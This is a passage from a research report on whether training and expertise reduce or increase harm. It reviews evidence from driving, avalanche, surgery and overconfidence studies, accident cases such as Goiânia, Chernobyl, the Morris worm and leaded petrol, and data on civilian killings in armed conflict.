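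Heesch and Ng (2017), in *Association between driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and crashes*, summarised the reviews published since 2010 and a few newer studies. They found no strong evidence that advanced driving courses, which teach ordinary drivers skills such as emergency braking and skid control, prevent crashes. Some of the reviews concluded that such courses make drivers overconfident and less careful. In an Italian study, people who had taken this kind of training were more likely to commit driving offences than those who had not.

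Training in noticing hazards and recognising one's own limits looks more promising. In this report's terms, it improves understanding, while a skid course improves capability. One review estimated that it reduces crash rates by 5 to 13 percent, but Heesch and Ng also report that no studies seem to link this training directly to crashes. Most studies tested people on simulators or computers, often within a week of the course, so the estimate is weak. The research on motor sport is weak too, since Heesch and Ng found only a few studies and most did not account for how far people drove.

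### Avalanche training

Skiers and snowmobilers also choose how much danger to accept. In January 1993, three skiers left the marked area at Vail, Colorado, despite the ski patrol's warning about avalanches. They had just finished a two-day avalanche course and were confident they could find safe snow. They chose a steep gully and set off an avalanche that killed one of them.

To find out whether such cases are typical, McCammon's *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States* examines 344 accidents from 1972 to 2000 in which the victims' level of training was known. McCammon gave each group a hazard score of up to seven, based on warning signs such as a high danger forecast or recent avalanches nearby, and a mitigation score of up to six, based on precautions such as carrying radio beacons or crossing a slope one at a time. He calculated relative risk by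 dividing the hazard score by one plus the mitigation score.

| Highest training in the group | Median hazard score | Median mitigation score | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Some awareness of avalanches | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Basic course | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Advanced training and years of experience | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

Victims with a basic course had gone into more hazardous conditions than any other group, including people who knew nothing about avalanches. The difference from the untrained victims is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). The course may have encouraged them to take on slopes they would otherwise have avoided. But they also took more precautions, so their relative risk was still lower than that of untrained victims. Some psychologists claim that people always adjust their behavior to keep their risk constant, a theory called risk homeostasis.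 If that were true here, relative risk would have been 1.0 in every row.

McCammon cautions that the scores describe only people who were in accidents. Precautions may change which trips end in one. If a course helps people survive moderate hazards, their remaining accidents will tend to happen in more hazardous places, even if they choose the same slopes as everyone else. The relative risk measure is also crude, because it gives every warning sign and precaution equal weight. It cannot show how likely a trained skier is to have an accident, which would require data on trips without accidents.

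McCammon and McNeil (2024), in *Risk Management Trends in U.S. Backcountry Avalanche Accidents*, examined 240 fatal accidents to skiers and snowboarders since 1974. In 56 percent of them, the group had formal training, had taken deliberate precautions or showed some competence at rescue. The share of such groups has grown, and a growing share of their accidents happen on the slopes that the forecast rated most dangerous. These figures alone do not show that training makes people more likely to die, because they cover only fatal accidents.

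However, avalanche education has spread widely over the same period, so trained people would make up more of the dead even if training had no effect. McCammon and McNeil also cite an estimate that winter use of the American backcountry has grown about eightfold since 1995, while deaths have stayed roughly constant. Deaths relative to use have therefore fallen to about an eighth of their 1995 level. Better equipment and forecasts may explain much of this decline. Even so, the figures are compatible with training saving lives overall but sometimes leading students onto dangerous slopes.

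### Surgeons late in their careers

Surgeons have less freedom than skiers to choose how dangerous their work is, and hospitals can check what happened to every patient. Duclos, Peix and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of experience on performance of individual surgeons in thyroid surgery*, followed 3,574 operations by 28 surgeons at five French hospitals and looked for two complications still present at least six months later. Among the patients they analysed, 2.08 percent had damage to a nerve that moves the vocal cords, and 2.69 percent had hypoparathyroidism, in which the small glands next to the thyroid no longer keep blood calcium high enough.

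Surgeons aged 35 to 50 caused hypoparathyroidism less often than younger or older colleagues. Harm was therefore lowest in mid-career, the opposite of the pattern that Craig describes. After adjustment for differences between patients, surgeons who had practised for 20 years or more had about 7.6 times the odds of causing hypoparathyroidism and 3.1 times the odds of causing nerve damage.

Duclos and colleagues found that the most experienced surgeons had no larger share of complex operations than the others, so getting harder cases does not seem to explain their results. They suggest that senior surgeons may be tired of repeating the same procedure or distracted by administrative work. Wilson, MacKenzie and Paleri, three surgeons who wrote to the journal in response, took up another possibility, that older surgeons use outdated methods.

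Surgeons with more years of practice are not necessarily more capable. If senior surgeons' skills or attention have declined, their results do not show that more capable surgeons do more harm. The study also compared surgeons of different ages at one time rather than following them through their careers, so the older ones may have trained differently.

The estimates are also very uncertain. The analysis included only 49 cases of nerve damage and 78 of hypoparathyroidism. The odds ratio of 7.6 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.8 to 32, and the ratio of 3.1 has an interval of just above 1 to 8.8. When Duclos and colleagues plotted individual surgeons' results for nerve damage, they found no relation to age or experience.

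Other studies of thyroid surgery give mixed results. *Clinical significance and risk factors of incidental parathyroidectomy after total thyroidectomy* reports that the rate of accidentally removing a neighbouring parathyroid gland was 41 percent for surgeons with less than 5 years of experience, 10 percent for those with 10 to 20 years, and 22 percent for those with more than 20. Its authors think the most experienced surgeons may have had harder cases. *Risk Factors for Calcium-Phosphate Disorders after Thyroid Surgery* measured experience by the number of operations instead of years, and found that hypoparathyroidism followed 12 percent of operations by experienced surgeons and 28 percent of those by less experienced colleagues. In all these studies, the least experienced surgeons were not the safest at protecting the glands, but the studies differ on whether results get worse again late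 in a career.

### Confidence after a little practice

Craig's explanation of the killing zone and the criticism of skid courses both assume that a little learning makes people overconfident. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory. In four of the six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018), people learned an unfamiliar task, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. The symptoms were useful but unreliable, so even a good diagnostician would sometimes be wrong. In an essay that Hot Air reposted as *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), Dunning and a co-author explain that participants learned after every case whether they had been right.

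The participants were not overconfident at the start. After only a few cases, their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, which Sanchez and Dunning call a "beginner's bubble". People had built elaborate theories from very little evidence, and many of the theories were wrong. As later cases exposed the errors, accuracy slowly improved and confidence levelled off for a while before rising again.

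In the other two studies, Sanchez and Dunning looked at surveys of financial knowledge. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose sharply with age among young adults, then levelled off until late adulthood, while actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily with age. This resembles the laboratory result, but the surveys compared people of different ages, who may differ in other ways.

The bubble could explain why beginners with some training take on too much, but the experiments measured confidence and accuracy, not harm. The bubble also appeared after a handful of cases, whereas a pilot with 300 hours has had long practice and passed a test. To test this explanation in pilots, researchers would have to ask them to predict their own performance at different stages of experience and then record which flights they chose to make.

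People often confuse the bubble with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the worst performers overestimate themselves the most. Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who published it in 1999, gave people tests of logic, grammar and humour and asked them to estimate how well they had done compared with others. The lowest scorers thought they were above average, while the highest scorers somewhat underestimated their rank. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to see their mistakes.

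Critics reply that the same pattern can appear even if poor performers are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. Suppose everybody guesses that they did better than 65 percent of people. The bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, will overestimate by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, at 87.5, will underestimate by 22.5. Regression to the mean adds to the effect. Some people score badly because they had a bad day, and they will seem overconfident if they judge themselves by their usual ability.

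Kruger and Dunning answered that when they corrected for the unreliability of the tests, the effect became smaller but did not disappear. They also had experimental evidence that poor performers judged their earlier answers more accurately after a short lesson in logic, as one would expect if they had been missing their mistakes out of ignorance. The dispute continued with a 2006 study, described in Wikipedia's *Dunning–Kruger effect*, that varied how difficult the tasks seemed. On moderately difficult tasks, the best and worst performers differed little in how well they predicted their own rank.

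Many poor performers seem to overrate themselves, but it is less certain that a special inability to see their own mistakes is the cause. The beginner's bubble, in which average confidence rises faster than average accuracy, does not depend on whether it is. Sanchez and Dunning followed the same learners from case to case and did not sort them by score, so regression to the mean cannot explain the bubble.

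### What accident records can show about cause

Accident rates can fall with experience even if nobody learns anything. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new pilots, half are careful and half are reckless. In every 100 hours of flying, a careful pilot has a 1 percent chance of an accident that ends their career, and a reckless one has a 10 percent chance. In the first 100 hours, 5.5 percent of the group have such an accident. By 1,000 hours, about 452 careful pilots and 174 reckless ones remain, and the rate for the next 100 hours is 3.5 percent. A researcher who compared the two rates might credit experience, even though each remaining pilot is as likely to have an accident as before.

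Selection can also make training look harmful, as it may have done with the race drivers. To test this, researchers would have to offer a course to volunteers, choose at random who gets it, and record how far everyone drives afterwards. The groups would have to be large because crashes are rare. If 5 percent of drivers crash in a year and a course prevents a tenth of those crashes, a trial would need about 28,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect within a year.

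Such a trial would show the effect of a course when people are free to change their behaviour, which a government needs to know before it pays for driving lessons. An employer who sets the route and timetable may care more about the effect of skill when the task stays the same. The two effects can differ, even in direction, so the results for bus drivers and race drivers do not contradict each other.

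Changes in the law can sometimes substitute for an experiment, because they apply to cautious and reckless people alike. Many states and countries have introduced graduated licensing, under which new drivers may not drive late at night or carry several passengers until they have more experience. Heesch and Ng report 20 to 40 percent fewer crashes among drivers under these restrictions. The studies mostly compare whole populations, so changes in roads or policing could explain some of the improvement. But the evidence is more consistent than it is for skid courses. Many of these rules reduce how often new drivers take the riskiest trips, without teaching them anything.

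## Investigations of technological accidents

Investigators of a single accident can often work out what the people involved failed to understand at the time, because they can question survivors, read logs and examine the wreckage. Statistics on pilots and surgeons show how often people do harm at each level of experience, but they rarely include this information. Investigators can also ask who else had the missing knowledge. In some accidents, specialists everywhere had it and only the people on the spot lacked it. In others, the system's designers had it but its users did not, or nobody had it.

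### Scavengers and a radioactive source

In September 1987, two men in Goiânia, Brazil, heard that a derelict clinic contained valuable equipment. They took apart a radiotherapy machine and carried the most promising piece home in a wheelbarrow. It held 93 grams of radioactive caesium chloride. *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), an investigation by the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a day-by-day account of what followed.

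One of the men pierced the capsule with a screwdriver, thought the powder might be gunpowder and tried to light it. He sold the pieces to the manager of a junkyard, who saw the powder glowing blue at night and thought it might be precious or supernatural. Friends and relatives took grains of it home. Some people rubbed it on their skin like carnival glitter, and a six-year-old girl handled it while eating.

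Both scavengers began vomiting on 13 September and blamed their food. Doctors diagnosed one of them and the junkyard manager's wife with an allergic reaction to food, and later suspected a tropical disease. The wife worked out for herself that the powder was to blame. On 28 September she and an employee took the remains of the source by bus to the city's public health department, where she told a doctor that they were killing her family. The next day a visiting physicist borrowed a radiation meter. It went off the scale while he was still some distance from the building, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He arrived just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

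Four people died, including the girl and the woman who had raised the alarm, and 28 had radiation burns. Officials monitored about 112,000 people and found contamination in or on 249 of them. Clean-up crews demolished seven houses and collected 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

The people who handled the powder knew nothing about radiation, but the clinic's owners understood its dangers. They had moved out in about 1985 and left the machine behind without notifying the licensing authority, although their licence required them to. The IAEA holds the licence holders professionally and morally responsible for the source. The Goiânia accident could therefore count as harm done either by ignorant people or by negligent experts. The scavengers would have left the machine alone if they had known more, but they also could not have hurt anyone with it if the owners had done their duty.

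The chemistry of the source also mattered, because the glow attracted people and the salt dissolved and spread easily. In a very similar accident in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 1983, the source was cobalt-60 and nobody died.

### The operators at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine tested whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. They were professionals, and their reactor had been the most successful of its type, but two of its properties made the test extremely dangerous.

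In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Control rods and cooling water slow the reaction by absorbing some of them. When the water at Chernobyl boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons than the water had, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. Other effects outweighed this one at normal power, but not at low power with few rods in the core.

The other problem was that each control rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to come down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. Under some conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore increase the reactor's power.

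Those conditions arose on the night of the test. A grid dispatcher had delayed the test, and the reactor had run at half power for about 11 hours. When the operators reduced the power further, it fell to 30 megawatts of heat, far below the planned 700. They could raise it only to 200, and only by withdrawing nearly all the rods, but they went ahead with the test. As the turbine slowed, the pumps slowed too, and more water turned to steam. The operators tried to shut the reactor down, but the rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. Within seconds, the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the rods probably contributed decisively to the surge.

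Engineers had discovered this flaw at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The reactor's chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none. Apparently many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

The operators also misunderstood a rule about keeping a minimum number of rods in the core. They thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that withdrawing rods strengthened the effect of the steam. They could not easily check whether they were following the rule, because the computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation.

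The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* reports 134 confirmed cases of acute radiation sickness, 28 of them fatal within weeks. The later toll is much less certain. UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* reports about 5,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people who were young at the time, and a forecast of up to 9,000 extra deaths from cancer. The Oman Observer's *Chernobyl, 40 years since disaster* contrasts a UN figure of 4,000 deaths in the three worst-affected countries with Greenpeace's estimate of nearly 100,000. Such estimates depend on models because a small increase in risk spread over millions of people cannot be detected among ordinary cancers.

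### How the verdict on Chernobyl changed

Soviet experts presented their explanation of the Chernobyl accident in Vienna four months after it happened. The IAEA's advisers accepted most of it. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor. Six years later the same advisory group withdrew several of the charges in a revised report, INSAG-7.

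| Issue | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Fall in power to 30 megawatts | The operator made an error | There may have been no error, and the cause is unknown |
| Switching off the emergency cooling | The operators broke the rules | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
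| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | It would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Too few rods in the core | The operators broke the rules | They did, but the danger was greater than INSAG-1 recognised, and they did not understand it |

The supposed ban on running the Chernobyl reactor below 700 megawatts came from oral statements by Soviet experts, who also left out the flaw in the control rods. Some foreign analysts could not reproduce the reported power surge from the steam effect alone, so they looked for another mechanism and came to suspect the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the flaw in 1987.

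The advisers had found the original explanation plausible and had not tried to develop alternatives. It was also convenient for Western nuclear professionals. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they were under pressure to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen at home, and they endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

INSAG-7 still held the operators partly responsible. They had changed the test on the spot when the reactor was already in an abnormal state, and their arrangement of the rods would have weakened the emergency shutdown even without the design flaw. The IAEA also cautioned that new information might change its account again. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, thought the account should change. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) disputed the claim that a high flow of coolant had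 caused boiling at the bottom of the core. He had gone to prison for his part in the accident, so he had an interest in blaming the design, but he could still be right about the physics.

The revision mainly changed the account of what the operators could have known and what the rules allowed, and changed less about what they did. A researcher classifying accidents by cause in 1987 would probably have attributed Chernobyl to incompetent operators. By 1993, the accident seemed at least as much the fault of designers who knew about a danger and failed to remove it.

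### A worm that copied itself too often

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. He had considerable experience and knew four ways to break into other people's computers. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in security. He meant the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed.

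Many copies on one computer would slow it down, so Morris programmed the worm to check each computer for an existing copy and to copy itself if there was none. He worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He also expected copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, typically every week or two.

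Simple arithmetic shows the mistake. Suppose a copy survives for a week and every computer it contacts already has the worm. If it contacts seven computers in that time, it makes one new copy, which replaces it. If it contacts 70, it makes ten copies, and each of those makes ten more. The one-in-seven rule was therefore safe only if a copy contacted no more than one computer a day. With a one-in-70 rule, the limit would have been ten a day, which is still very few for a program. In Computerwoche, the security expert Steven Bellovin says that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth".

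Morris released the worm on 2 November and soon saw that it was spreading far too fast. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Hoy, Brewer and colleagues (1989), in the US General Accounting Office report *Computer Security*, put the number of infected computers at up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 on the internet. Most sites got rid of the worm within two days, and it apparently did no permanent damage, although a few changes to the program could have made it much more destructive. The cost of dealing with it ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

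Exponential growth was no secret, unlike the flaw at Chernobyl, and a trial on a few isolated machines might have revealed the problem. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, reports that a university commission accused Morris of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. The commission also said the break-ins did not take genius, because the Unix operating system's weaknesses were well known. Morris was capable of breaking into thousands of computers but did not understand his program well enough to predict what it would do there.

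Morris's case also shows that error and intent can be mixed. He meant to enter the computers without permission but not to disable them. A jury convicted him, and the appeals court ruled that the government had to prove only that he intended the entry, not the damage.

### The largest American bomb

The 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test was far more powerful than its designers predicted because they had misjudged one of the two lithium isotopes. Nobody could have looked up the true yield beforehand. In the comments on his post *Castle Bravo revisited*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear weapons, explains that, as he understands it, the designers were unsure how well that isotope would burn and were already planning to test it. On this account, they knew about the gap in their knowledge but underestimated how much it mattered.

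The fallout was more predictable than the yield. Two-thirds of the bomb's energy came from fission, which creates radioactive debris. The bomb also exploded on a coral reef, which shattered into particles heavy enough to fall back quickly, while still very radioactive. The United States had exploded another large hydrogen bomb on a reef in 1952, in a test called Mike, which produced much the same contamination. But the wind had carried that fallout over the open sea, and the only monitoring seems to have been on islands, so many planners thought that Mike had produced very little.

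*Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), estimates that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Some fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours, before they were evacuated. Wellerstein concludes that the radiological disaster was avoidable despite uncertainties about yield and weather. The designers' mistake about lithium made the disaster worse, but an explosion of the predicted 6 megatons on the reef would probably also have produced dangerous fallout.

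### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, was responsible for two products that harmed people worldwide. In 1921 he discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, and companies began to sell leaded petrol in 1923. Later in the decade he led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as gases for refrigerators. Ignorance contributed to both harms, but people also played down the known dangers of lead.

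In the 1920s, nobody knew how much harm small doses of lead do to children. Researchers did not produce strong evidence that low levels reduce intelligence until the 1970s. But doctors had long known that lead is a poison that builds up in the body. When the US Surgeon General asked in 1922 whether leaded petrol was safe, Midgley replied that the question had been seriously considered, but admitted that there were no experimental data. Early in 1923 he had to take time off because working with lead had made him ill.

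In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a refinery in New Jersey. Midgley responded by washing his hands in the liquid and inhaling its vapour in front of reporters. At a government conference in 1925, the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. A committee then examined drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. However, it said harm might appear after longer exposure and recommended further studies. For decades the lead industry paid for most of that research.

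McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that by 2015 lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered Americans' IQs by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. Better knowledge of the effects of small doses might have persuaded the committee to recommend a ban. Whether it would have changed the minds of manufacturers who carried on after their workers died is less clear. To that extent they resemble Hawking's dam builder, who expects some damage and goes ahead. Midgley may have been sincere, though, since he took the same risks himself.

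The ignorance about CFCs was real. CFCs replaced refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked, and Midgley showed in 1930 that he could inhale a CFC and then use it to blow out a candle. By the standards of the time, he had made refrigerators safer. More than four decades later, in 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained that sunlight breaks CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987. The harm to people is mainly additional skin cancers and cataracts, which researchers can only estimate because they cannot trace individual cases to CFCs.

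CFCs react with almost nothing, which made them safe to use in a kitchen but also allowed them to survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. More skill at ordinary safety testing would not have revealed this. Chemists took more than 40 years to see their mistake, while the physicists at Castle Bravo saw theirs within seconds.

### Slips, rules and reasoning

These people made different kinds of mistakes. In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason, building on work by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, distinguishes three:

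- A *slip* occurs when the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, for example by pressing the button next to the intended one.
- In a *rule-based mistake*, someone treats a situation as a familiar one and applies a rule that does not fit, or applies a bad rule.
- In a *knowledge-based mistake*, someone has no ready rule, reasons the problem out and goes wrong because of an incomplete or false picture of it.

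The doctors in Goiânia made rule-based mistakes when they blamed vomiting and diarrhoea on bad food, which is the cause in most patients. The operators at Chernobyl also followed a rule when they lowered the rods, and that rule is right for nearly every reactor in trouble. Morris and the designers of Castle Bravo were doing something new and made knowledge-based mistakes.

Beginners have few rules, so they must reason about problems that an expert would find trivial. Practice gives them more rules and makes many actions automatic. Experts therefore make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors are slips and misapplied rules. Experience causes some of these errors, as when a driver on a day off absent-mindedly takes the road to work.

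Experts still make knowledge-based mistakes because they also meet new problems. Suppose an engineer performs 10,000 routine actions a year and slips once in every 1,000. She also deals with 20 new problems and gets a quarter of them wrong. She makes ten slips and five knowledge-based mistakes, so most of her errors are slips, but a new problem is 250 times as likely to go wrong as a routine action. Moving experts from routine work to new problems may therefore raise their failure rate.

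Reason separates these errors from *violations*, in which people deliberately depart from a rule. To tell errors from violations, investigators need to know both the rule and what the person was thinking, and they may be mistaken about either. INSAG-1, for example, listed some violations at Chernobyl of rules that turned out not to exist.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents happen however skilled the operators are. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His theory depends on two properties of a system. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and often cannot see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time or slack to recover. A university is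 complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom stops the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

In such a system, Perrow argued, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Better management cannot fully prevent them, because it faces contradictory demands. Operators need the freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires central control and immediate obedience. Extra safety devices can also make matters worse by adding more parts that interact. In terms of the simple models, Perrow claimed that these systems have a residual failure rate that no operator can remove. He concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear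 weapons.

Chernobyl supports part of this argument. The test was meant to improve safety, and the emergency shutdown probably made the surge worse. But the accident was not inevitable in Perrow's sense, because engineers had found the flaw in the control rods three years earlier. An organisation that acted on such discoveries would probably have prevented it.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that did better. They studied American air traffic control, an electricity company and naval aircraft carriers, where young crews with a high turnover land jets on a moving deck. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described how these organisations follow the normal hierarchy in quiet periods, but when the pace rises, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. On a carrier,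 even a junior sailor can stop a landing. This finding is a direct answer to Perrow, since it suggests that one organisation can combine central control with room to improvise. These "high-reliability organisations" also train constantly and reward people for reporting their own mistakes.

However, the researchers chose organisations already known for their reliability. Without a comparison group, they could not show that less reliable organisations lacked the same practices. Crews on an aircraft carrier also repeat the same operation many times and see at once when it goes wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo could not practise in this way, and such practice would not have helped Midgley learn about the ozone layer.

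The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, which seemed to favour the reliability researchers. But Sagan found many close calls, some of them caused by safety measures, and evidence that military organisations had concealed or explained away their mistakes. He thought this fitted Perrow's theory better. His opponents could reply that safeguards had stopped every close call. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because it predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how soon. The carrier studies are good evidence that organisations can greatly reduce the failure rate of dangerous work, but they cannot show that it falls to zero.

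### What case studies leave out

Investigators know how events turned out, and this affects their judgement. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known historical conflict and told some of them that it had a particular outcome. They thought that outcome had been more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. In 1983, the discovery at Ignalina was one of many engineering problems, and people had to judge its importance without knowing which one would matter. After Chernobyl, it looks like an unmistakable warning. Investigators who ask who could have known about a danger will therefore tend to identify too many people.

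Famous disasters are also a biased sample. A disaster becomes famous when the harm is severe, and severe harm usually requires a powerful technology, which experts have built or operate. Castle Bravo and leaded petrol are famous for this reason, while the far more numerous accidents that amateurs have with ladders and electrical wiring are not. A collection of famous disasters will therefore include many caused by experts, whether or not experts do more harm in total.

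Investigators cannot show that ignorance raises the risk of disaster just by finding it in most disasters. Suppose that 1,000 factories have operators who do not fully understand their equipment, and 1 percent of these factories have a disaster. Another 100 factories have operators who do understand their equipment, but they handle more dangerous chemicals, and 5 percent of them have a disaster. Investigators would find ignorance in ten of the 15 disasters, even though the factories with ignorant operators had one-fifth the disaster rate of the others. To measure the effect of ignorance, investigators would have to compare operators who understand their equipment with operators who do not, in factories that do equally dangerous work.

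They would also have to count the times when ignorance did no harm. These cases rarely lead to an investigation, although a few appear in the histories of the disasters. Planners misunderstood the fallout from the Mike test, but the wind blew out to sea, so nobody on the islands suffered. The staff at Ignalina found the flaw in the rods without losing a reactor. Some industries try to collect such cases systematically. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential scheme to which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report incidents that ended safely. But the scheme is voluntary, so it cannot show how often such incidents occur, and people can report only the mistakes they noticed.

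## Armed conflict: states, rebels and terrorist groups

Most killing in armed conflict is deliberate, so by the formula for total harm, more capability should make things worse in every respect. But soldiers also kill civilians because they are hungry, frightened or out of their commanders' control, and leaders start wars they wrongly expect to win. Researchers have tested these explanations with databases that link deaths to particular governments, rebel groups and terrorist organisations.

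### Who kills civilians

The most widely used counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, which puts deaths from organised violence in 2025 at about 244,600 (*UCDP*, 2026). According to *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), about 153,000 of these deaths occurred in conflicts involving at least one state. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700. Fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, killed about 14,500.

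Battle deaths do not show whether strong or weak organisations are more dangerous, because both sides cause them. A better measure is *one-sided violence*, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's (UCDP) term for the use of armed force against civilians by a government or an organised group. The *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) sets a threshold of 25 deaths a year for each government or group.

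By this measure, governments have killed more civilians than rebels have. Chae (2025), in *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts*, reports that state forces killed 976,843 civilians in internal conflicts and rebels killed 528,995, which puts the states' share at 65 percent. Chae dates these totals from 1946 to 2022, but Uppsala's data on one-sided violence begin in 1989, so the totals almost certainly cover only about three decades.

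Rebel groups also outnumber governments, by 195 to 60 in Chae's sample, which covers 1990 to 2011. If that ratio held for the whole period, the average government killed about six times as many civilians as the average rebel group.

Much of the difference comes from Rwanda. The sociologist Charles Tilly notes that the country had close to a million deaths from collective violence in the 1990s. Its government organised the 1994 genocide, which killed at least half a million people. The gap between Chae's two totals is about 448,000, so without the genocide the rebels' total would probably be equal or slightly higher.

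The share of violence committed by governments can also change quickly. In 2022 the Ethiopian, Eritrean and Russian governments committed most of the one-sided violence in the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine, according to *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states*. In 2025 governments killed almost 5,900 of about 76,500 victims worldwide, or 8 percent. Non-state forces in Sudan killed most of the others, above all the paramilitaries who massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher. Although they were not a government, these paramilitaries were strong enough to take the city, which was the army's last major stronghold in Darfur.

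The counts probably understate how many people governments kill. Uppsala excludes people whom a government kills in custody. Chae points out that governments can also leave the killing to friendly militias, and those deaths may not be attributed to the government.

### Strong armies and weak armies

Chae contrasts two civil wars. In 2008 soldiers of Somalia's transitional government abandoned their posts in Mogadishu, shelled residential areas, and raped and murdered civilians. Observers blamed the government's weakness. In 2009 Sri Lanka spent more than 30 times as much on its military as Somalia did, and about $151,000 per soldier compared with Somalia's $2,000. Yet its army shelled an area near a "no fire zone" where the government had allegedly told civilians to gather, and killed or wounded 430 Tamils in two days.

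A weak army endangers civilians because its commanders cannot stop soldiers from looting or taking revenge. Troops who run out of supplies take them from villagers, and troops with poor intelligence cannot tell rebels from bystanders. More capability should reduce these harms. But some governments want to kill civilians, either to break support for the rebels or to get rid of a group they hate, and a strong army is better at doing that.

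In Chae's view, the outcome depends on the political consequences leaders face for killing civilians. Voters and rival politicians can punish the leaders of a democracy, but a dictator has less to fear from them, and an ethnic group shut out of power has few ways to punish anyone.

To test this, Chae examined every internal conflict from 1990 to 2011 with at least 25 battle deaths. Each observation is one government fighting one rebel group in one year. Chae measured military capacity with a single score based on the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier in the previous year. Chae used logistic regression to estimate how this score affects the probability that the government commits one-sided violence, after adjusting for the rebels' strength, battle deaths, national income, population and other factors. Governments committed such violence in 35 percent of the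 848 observations.

On its own, military capacity made no detectable difference. Chae then let its effect vary with the type of government or with the status of the ethnic groups on the rebel side. The table gives the estimated effect of raising capacity from the average to one standard deviation above it.

| Setting | Change in the probability of one-sided violence |
|---|---|
| Full dictatorship | +28 percentage points |
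| Halfway between dictatorship and democracy | +10 |
| Full democracy | −9 |
| Rebels linked to an ethnic group excluded from power | +16 |
| Rebels linked only to ethnic groups that share power | −6 |

Strong armies could therefore be more dangerous or less dangerous, depending on who controlled them. These two effects cancelled out in the simpler analysis of whether strong armies kill more civilians, which made strength appear not to matter.

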